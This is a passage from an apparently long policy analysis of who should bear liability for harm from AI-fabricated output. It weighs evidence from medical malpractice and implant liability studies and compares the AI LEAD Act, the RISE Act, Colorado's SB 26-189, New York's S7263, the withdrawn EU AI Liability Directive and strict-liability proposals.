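Medicine has better data, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering and similar harm between 2003 and 2005. It compared their hospitals with those in states that had not introduced caps, using standard indicators of preventable harm such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Safety gradually worsened in the states with caps, as deterrence theory predicts when the damages for a mistake are reduced.

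Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, estimated that damage caps and similar reforms had at most a modest effect on quality. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Doctors seemed to respond more when a state changed the legal standard for judging their care from local custom to national practice.

Most other research is closer to the second result. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between greater liability risk and better care. Zabinski and Black's study is therefore good evidence that liability can deter carelessness, but not that it usually does.

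The gradual decline in those five states is only a partial guide to how AI developers would respond to liability. Hospitals changed over several years, whereas a developer may have replaced a model several times before a court decides a claim about one of its answers. Insurers also pay most malpractice awards, which weakens the incentive for doctors, while a large developer may pay much of an award itself. A developer that did respond to liability could do so much faster than a hospital, because a single update can change the answers that millions of users receive, while a hospital's safety depends on the habits of many people.

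Frakes and Jena's explanation for their result applies better to AI. If courts judge doctors only against what their colleagues do, a larger award gives them no reason to do better. The Hangzhou court's expectation that chatbots reach the market average has the same weakness, and weekly updates do not remove it. Courts or regulators might achieve more by requiring a specific safeguard, such as checking every dose against a drug database, than by raising damages.

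### Product liability and medical implants

The best evidence that liability can also discourage useful products comes from implants. Around 1990, after the manufacturer of faulty jaw implants had gone bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied it with a small amount of Teflon. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and DuPont and other large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

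*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the rise in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials did not change significantly, so the damage was to the suppliers' customers, the implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded most suppliers from liability.

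A developer that supplies the model for another company's health chatbot is in a similar position to DuPont. If it earns $30,000 a year from a small deployer and could owe millions to the deployer's patients, it may refuse the business. But implants were a tiny market for DuPont, whereas about 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures cited by Chen and colleagues. A developer is unlikely to abandon a use that popular. It can also make its product safer through an update, while DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about specialised uses with small revenues than about general chatbots. Its results are also based on patent counts, which measure invention rather than safety.

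Fear of harm can also encourage invention. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) examines medical scanners after news reports in late 2009 that some CT machines had exposed patients to too much radiation. Companies then developed more technology to reduce radiation and released more new products. Here, too, publicity and the risk of lawsuits rose together, and Galasso and Luo attribute the change to how dangerous people thought the machines were. Scanner makers could redesign the product that caused the harm, so they resemble AI developers more closely than the suppliers of Teflon do.

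### What doctors do when they expect to be responsible

A doctor worried about being sued needs to know whether courts are more likely to blame them for following AI advice or for rejecting it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, judged a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American participants rated the reasonableness of accepting the advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74. When it had recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were statistically equivalent.

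The second result is more relevant to fabricated output, since a wrong dose is not standard care. It suggests that doctors who follow unusual AI advice may not expect much more blame than those who overrule it, which would weaken their incentive to check the advice. But the participants did not learn that the AI had made anything up, and they might have judged the doctor more harshly if they had.

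In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested whether a doctor's stated responsibility changes how they use AI. They randomly divided 96 Chinese doctors into four equal groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise the diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

| What the doctors were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
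|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Their responsibility was emphasised whenever they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. However, with only 24 doctors in each group, the true effect could have been up to about nine percentage points in either direction. The lower score under equal responsibility could be due to chance. The improvement in the last group is clearer, but the reminder may have worked by making doctors stop and think, regardless of its wording about responsibility.

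The doctors were not at risk of a lawsuit and had no real patients, so the experiment shows how people react to a statement about responsibility rather than to the prospect of paying damages. It also provides no evidence about developers. However, the reminder suits software that changes every week, because a deployer could add one to a dosing tool in its next update and measure within days whether doctors caught more of the wrong doses, without waiting for a court to change the law.

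## Proposed and newly enacted allocations

Legislators can change who pays for harm from fabricated output without waiting for the courts. Several have tried, but most measures have stalled, and the one that became law does not cover the client's missed deadline.

One test helps to compare these allocations. Suppose the research assistant answers a million deadline questions a year and fabricates 3% of the answers. As before, 2% of the false deadlines go uncaught, and each of those costs a client $50,000. Each percentage point of fabrication then costs clients $10 million a year. Cutting the rate from 3% to 2% would be worth doing if it cost the developer $4 million. But the developer has a financial reason to do it only if it expects to save more than $4 million in damages or to win enough new customers.

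| Measure | Who would pay | Fault standard | Harm covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers, and deployers in some situations | Negligence, broken promise or defective product | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational | Bill; not passed |
| RISE Act (US) | Professionals; a developer that meets disclosure rules pays only if reckless or worse | Recklessness, for those developers | Any harm from errors in professional work | Bill; not passed |
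| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers, by share of fault | Set by existing discrimination law | Unlawful discrimination | Enacted; due to start 1 January 2027 |
| New York S7263 | Companies that run chatbots | Apparently none | Actual damages from professional advice | Bill; in committee |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault under national law | Fault, with help in proving causation | Whatever national law covers | Withdrawn |

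The table leaves out the EU's new product liability directive. The directive mainly covers physical harm, so it gives developers no reason to reduce false answers about deadlines.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. It would allow four kinds of claim against the developer of an AI system in federal court:

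- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- The system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, however careful the developer had been.

Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the client could sue as well as the patient. The builder's position is less certain, because the bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, which seems to leave out an incorporated firm.

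The bill counts training, testing and unexpected behaviour as part of a model's design, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the model to invent regulations. But for a design claim, the client would ordinarily have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill sets this requirement for negligence claims but does not repeat it for strict liability. A court might therefore let the client win under strict liability without describing a better design, or it might apply the requirement there too, since the bill does not define a "defective condition".

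The choice affects whether the developer gains from the extra percentage point. If clients must describe a better design, the developer gains only if it expects them to prove that the $4 million improvement was available. They could probably prove this for a source check, but not for a technique nobody has invented. If clients need not describe one, and courts treat each false deadline as a defect, the improvement saves the developer $10 million in damages, a net gain of $6 million. A court could still decide that a legal research tool with a 3% error rate is not "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase that usually refers to physical danger.

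Under the bill, a developer would not have to warn about an open and obvious risk, although courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to users under 18. The developer also would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification.

Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer could pay, the court would have to dismiss from the case a deployer that was not otherwise liable. In the deadline example, the legal-information company might count as a developer because it designed the research assistant. The client could still sue the adviser for malpractice, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

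The AI LEAD Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability. A deployer could use this to challenge a cap of 12 months' fees, like the one in Anthropic's terms.

In Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, Durbin predicts that lawsuits will force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". Congress has not enacted the bill, so that prediction is untested. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes on the bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one AI bill as enacted by early August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images. The Hawley-Durbin bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

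### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis took nearly the opposite approach in the *RISE Act of 2025*, another bill in the U.S. Congress. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors, including "fabricated" output, when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client.

To qualify for the protection, a developer must publish a model card and the model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, performance, limits and safeguards, and the specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also explain known limitations and failures to professionals. It may withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gives written reasons. The protection does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

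If the adviser is a licensed lawyer and the developer has met these conditions, the client could not recover the $50,000 from the developer, even if the developer had carelessly left out a cheap source check. Reducing fabrication from 3% to 2% would therefore not lower the damages the developer pays.

The immunity would also protect the legal-information company, because the bill treats a company that sells an AI product under its own name as a developer. The immunity seems broad enough to defeat even a claim that the company broke a promise to provide correct deadlines. The bill's definition of an error includes failure at a task that the product is claimed to perform, and the bill preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation but not for ordinary breach of contract.

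In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis defends the bill on the ground that professionals would still have a duty to verify output and stand behind their advice. An economic argument also supports the bill. De Chiara and colleagues' case for developer liability assumes that users cannot see how accurate a system is, but if model cards reported error rates on legal deadlines, law firms could choose the more accurate tool, and the developer might recover its $4 million through sales.

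The bill does not guarantee that firms would get this information. It requires "performance metrics" at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, but does not specify which subjects the metrics must cover. A developer could report a good average score on general questions without showing the lawyer how reliable the model is on appeal deadlines.

The duty to update has a similar weakness. A developer must revise its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only for harm the delay causes. A developer that tests its model less will also discover fewer failures it has to publish.

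A patient who asked a chatbot directly for a dose could still sue its developer, because no professional was involved, but a patient whose doctor copied the same dose from the same chatbot could not. Developers often offer one model to everybody, so doctors and lawyers might benefit from improvements that developers make to avoid claims by lay users. They are less likely to benefit when they ask specialised questions that only professionals ask.

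The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025. Its planned starting date, 1 December 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits.

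If such a decision breaks state discrimination law, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The claimant still has to prove discrimination under existing law. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts are void, but both companies may buy insurance.

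The law could occasionally apply to fabricated output. Suppose a recruitment tool that ranks applicants invents criminal convictions for some of them. If most of those applicants are from one ethnic group, the developer may owe part of the damages, so it would gain by reducing the errors. The rule on dividing fault gives the developer no such incentive if the tool makes these errors equally often for everyone. Rejected applicants would have a right to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision, but only the attorney general can enforce those rights.

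The research assistant's developer would gain nothing under this law from making the tool give fewer false deadlines, because the tool does not help anyone decide whether a person gets a job or a loan. The law also excludes general chatbots that are not marketed or intended for such decisions and whose terms of use prohibit using them that way.

It requires developers of covered systems to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. The same requirement would be useful for research assistants. A deployer that knew its model had changed overnight could repeat its tests before customers found the new errors.

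xAI and the US Justice Department each sued over the earlier Colorado law in April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

### Chatbots that give professional advice

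New York's *Senate Bill S7263A* would impose liability for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals. Yolin (2026) explained in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the version before the Senate in March would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed person may give. It would have applied to anyone who owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, but not to a developer that only licensed the technology to them.

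According to the law firm Dechert, the bill would have let injured people claim their actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful. Companies would have had to tell users they were talking to an AI system, but this notice would not have protected the companies from liability. The bill apparently required no proof of carelessness.

If the client had asked a public chatbot about the deadline directly, the company running it could owe $50,000 under that version. The company would gain by reducing false deadlines, but it could also avoid liability by refusing legal questions altogether. A developer that runs its own chatbot, such as OpenAI, would have a direct incentive to improve accuracy. A developer that only licenses its model would have that incentive only if its customers were willing to pay for greater accuracy. The adviser's research assistant might fall outside the bill,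 because giving information to a lawyer is not usually the practice of law.

Critics object that the bill is too vague. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill would reach far beyond impersonation and leave courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. For example, anyone may publish the rule that sets an appeal deadline, but telling a particular client that the rule gives them until Friday looks much more like legal advice.

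The New York bill reached its third reading in the Senate in March but went to the Rules Committee on 5 June. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as pending there. Measures in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee are narrower and mainly concern mental health care.

### Federal pre-emption

Since December 2025, the Trump administration has pressed for federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. An executive order created a task force to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation.

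Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out on 29 November that none of these is a statute. They have not removed Colorado's rule on dividing fault or stopped New York from passing its bill. The state negligence law the client relies on also remains in force.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the White House's request. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve rules for deployers and users, as well as generally applicable law, which presumably includes negligence. Colorado's documentation duties for developers might therefore be at risk, while its division of fault looks safer. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed in November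 that states also keep any rules more protective than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes broad immunity for developers less likely.

### The withdrawn EU directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who could not trace how someone's carelessness had affected an AI system. A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage and that the system's output caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, but the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

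For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. For other systems, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would have done little about fabricated output because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only supplied information or advice and a person then decided what to do. That exclusion would have covered the adviser who read "60 days" and filed late, so the developer would have gained nothing from the extra percentage point. The proposal was better suited to an AI agent that filed the appeal by itself.

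In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach, but no replacement appears to have followed.

### A negligence shield for users

*Whodunit?*, Pearson's student article in the Arizona State Law Journal, proposes protecting users from liability for harm done by an AI model unless they were at least reckless. A plaintiff could overcome this protection by showing that the user had expertise in AI, had seen the same model cause similar harm before, or had chosen a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

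Liability would shift from the user to the developer or, if a different company had brought the model to market, to that company. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who posts an AI-invented scandal without knowing it is false and faces a defamation suit. Ordinary users cannot tell which requests are risky, so fear of liability might make them give up many useful ones. Developers know more about how their models fail and can block dangerous uses more precisely.

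This argument explains why users should not have to predict errors better than it explains why they should not have to check for them. The blogger can look for the newspaper report that a chatbot cites without knowing anything about neural networks. The adviser can look up a deadline for $10, but would have less reason to do so if shielded from liability. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, would keep careless users liable alongside deployers.

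Pearson answers that the shield protects only people who do not understand AI. Few lawyers could now claim never to have heard of invented citations, so a court might well deny them the shield. Lay users such as the blogger would keep it, and anyone they defamed could sue a company much more likely to be able to pay.

A larger problem is that the proposal could weaken developers' incentive to improve their models. Pearson suggests that a company could make new users take a tutorial about the model's shortcomings, after which they would know enough to lose the shield. In the deadline example, the legal-information company could spend $4 million to avoid $10 million in damages, or spend far less on a tutorial and move the liability back to advisers. Pearson considers the tutorial an advantage because it educates users, but once they have taken it, the extra percentage point no longer reduces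 the damages the company owes. Under De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule, the developer at least pays when the user did check.

### Strict liability for developers

A broad strict liability rule would pass the test most clearly. The developer would pay for every uncaught false deadline, so the $4 million improvement would save it $10 million. The saving would be the same whether the improvement was a known safeguard or came from research that no plaintiff could have described in court.

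Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who defend stricter rules with modern general-purpose models in mind. Renee Henson supports strict liability for catastrophic harms, and Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages for advanced AI. Both are mainly concerned with dangers far greater than a missed deadline, so their rules might not cover ordinary fabricated output even if courts accepted their arguments.

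Opponents fear that such a rule would discourage development, one of Pearson's reasons for rejecting strict product liability. With a 3% fabrication rate, damages would average $30 per deadline question. If advisers valued an answer at $20, the developer would have to withdraw the tool or improve it. Supporters can reply that a tool that does $30 of harm for $20 of benefit should not be on sale in that form. In defending the user shield against a similar worry, Pearson notes that competition and the prospect of large profits may keep companies developing AI whatever the liability rule.

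That reply is weaker when other people benefit too. Suppose each answer also brings $15 of benefit to clients who could not otherwise afford advice, but the developer cannot charge for it. The tool then brings $35 of benefit and $30 of harm per question, but strict liability would drive it off the market. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. A legislature could reduce the problem by applying strict liability only to specialised products whose buyers receive most of the benefit, and leaving general chatbots under negligence.

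Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating risks is weaker here. The client would need to prove only the false answer and the loss, so a test report showing that the developer knew about the problem would add little to an ordinary claim. The report could matter much more if courts also awarded punitive damages for ignoring known dangers. Ramakrishnan does not expect any liability rule to solve this problem fully, and wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed.
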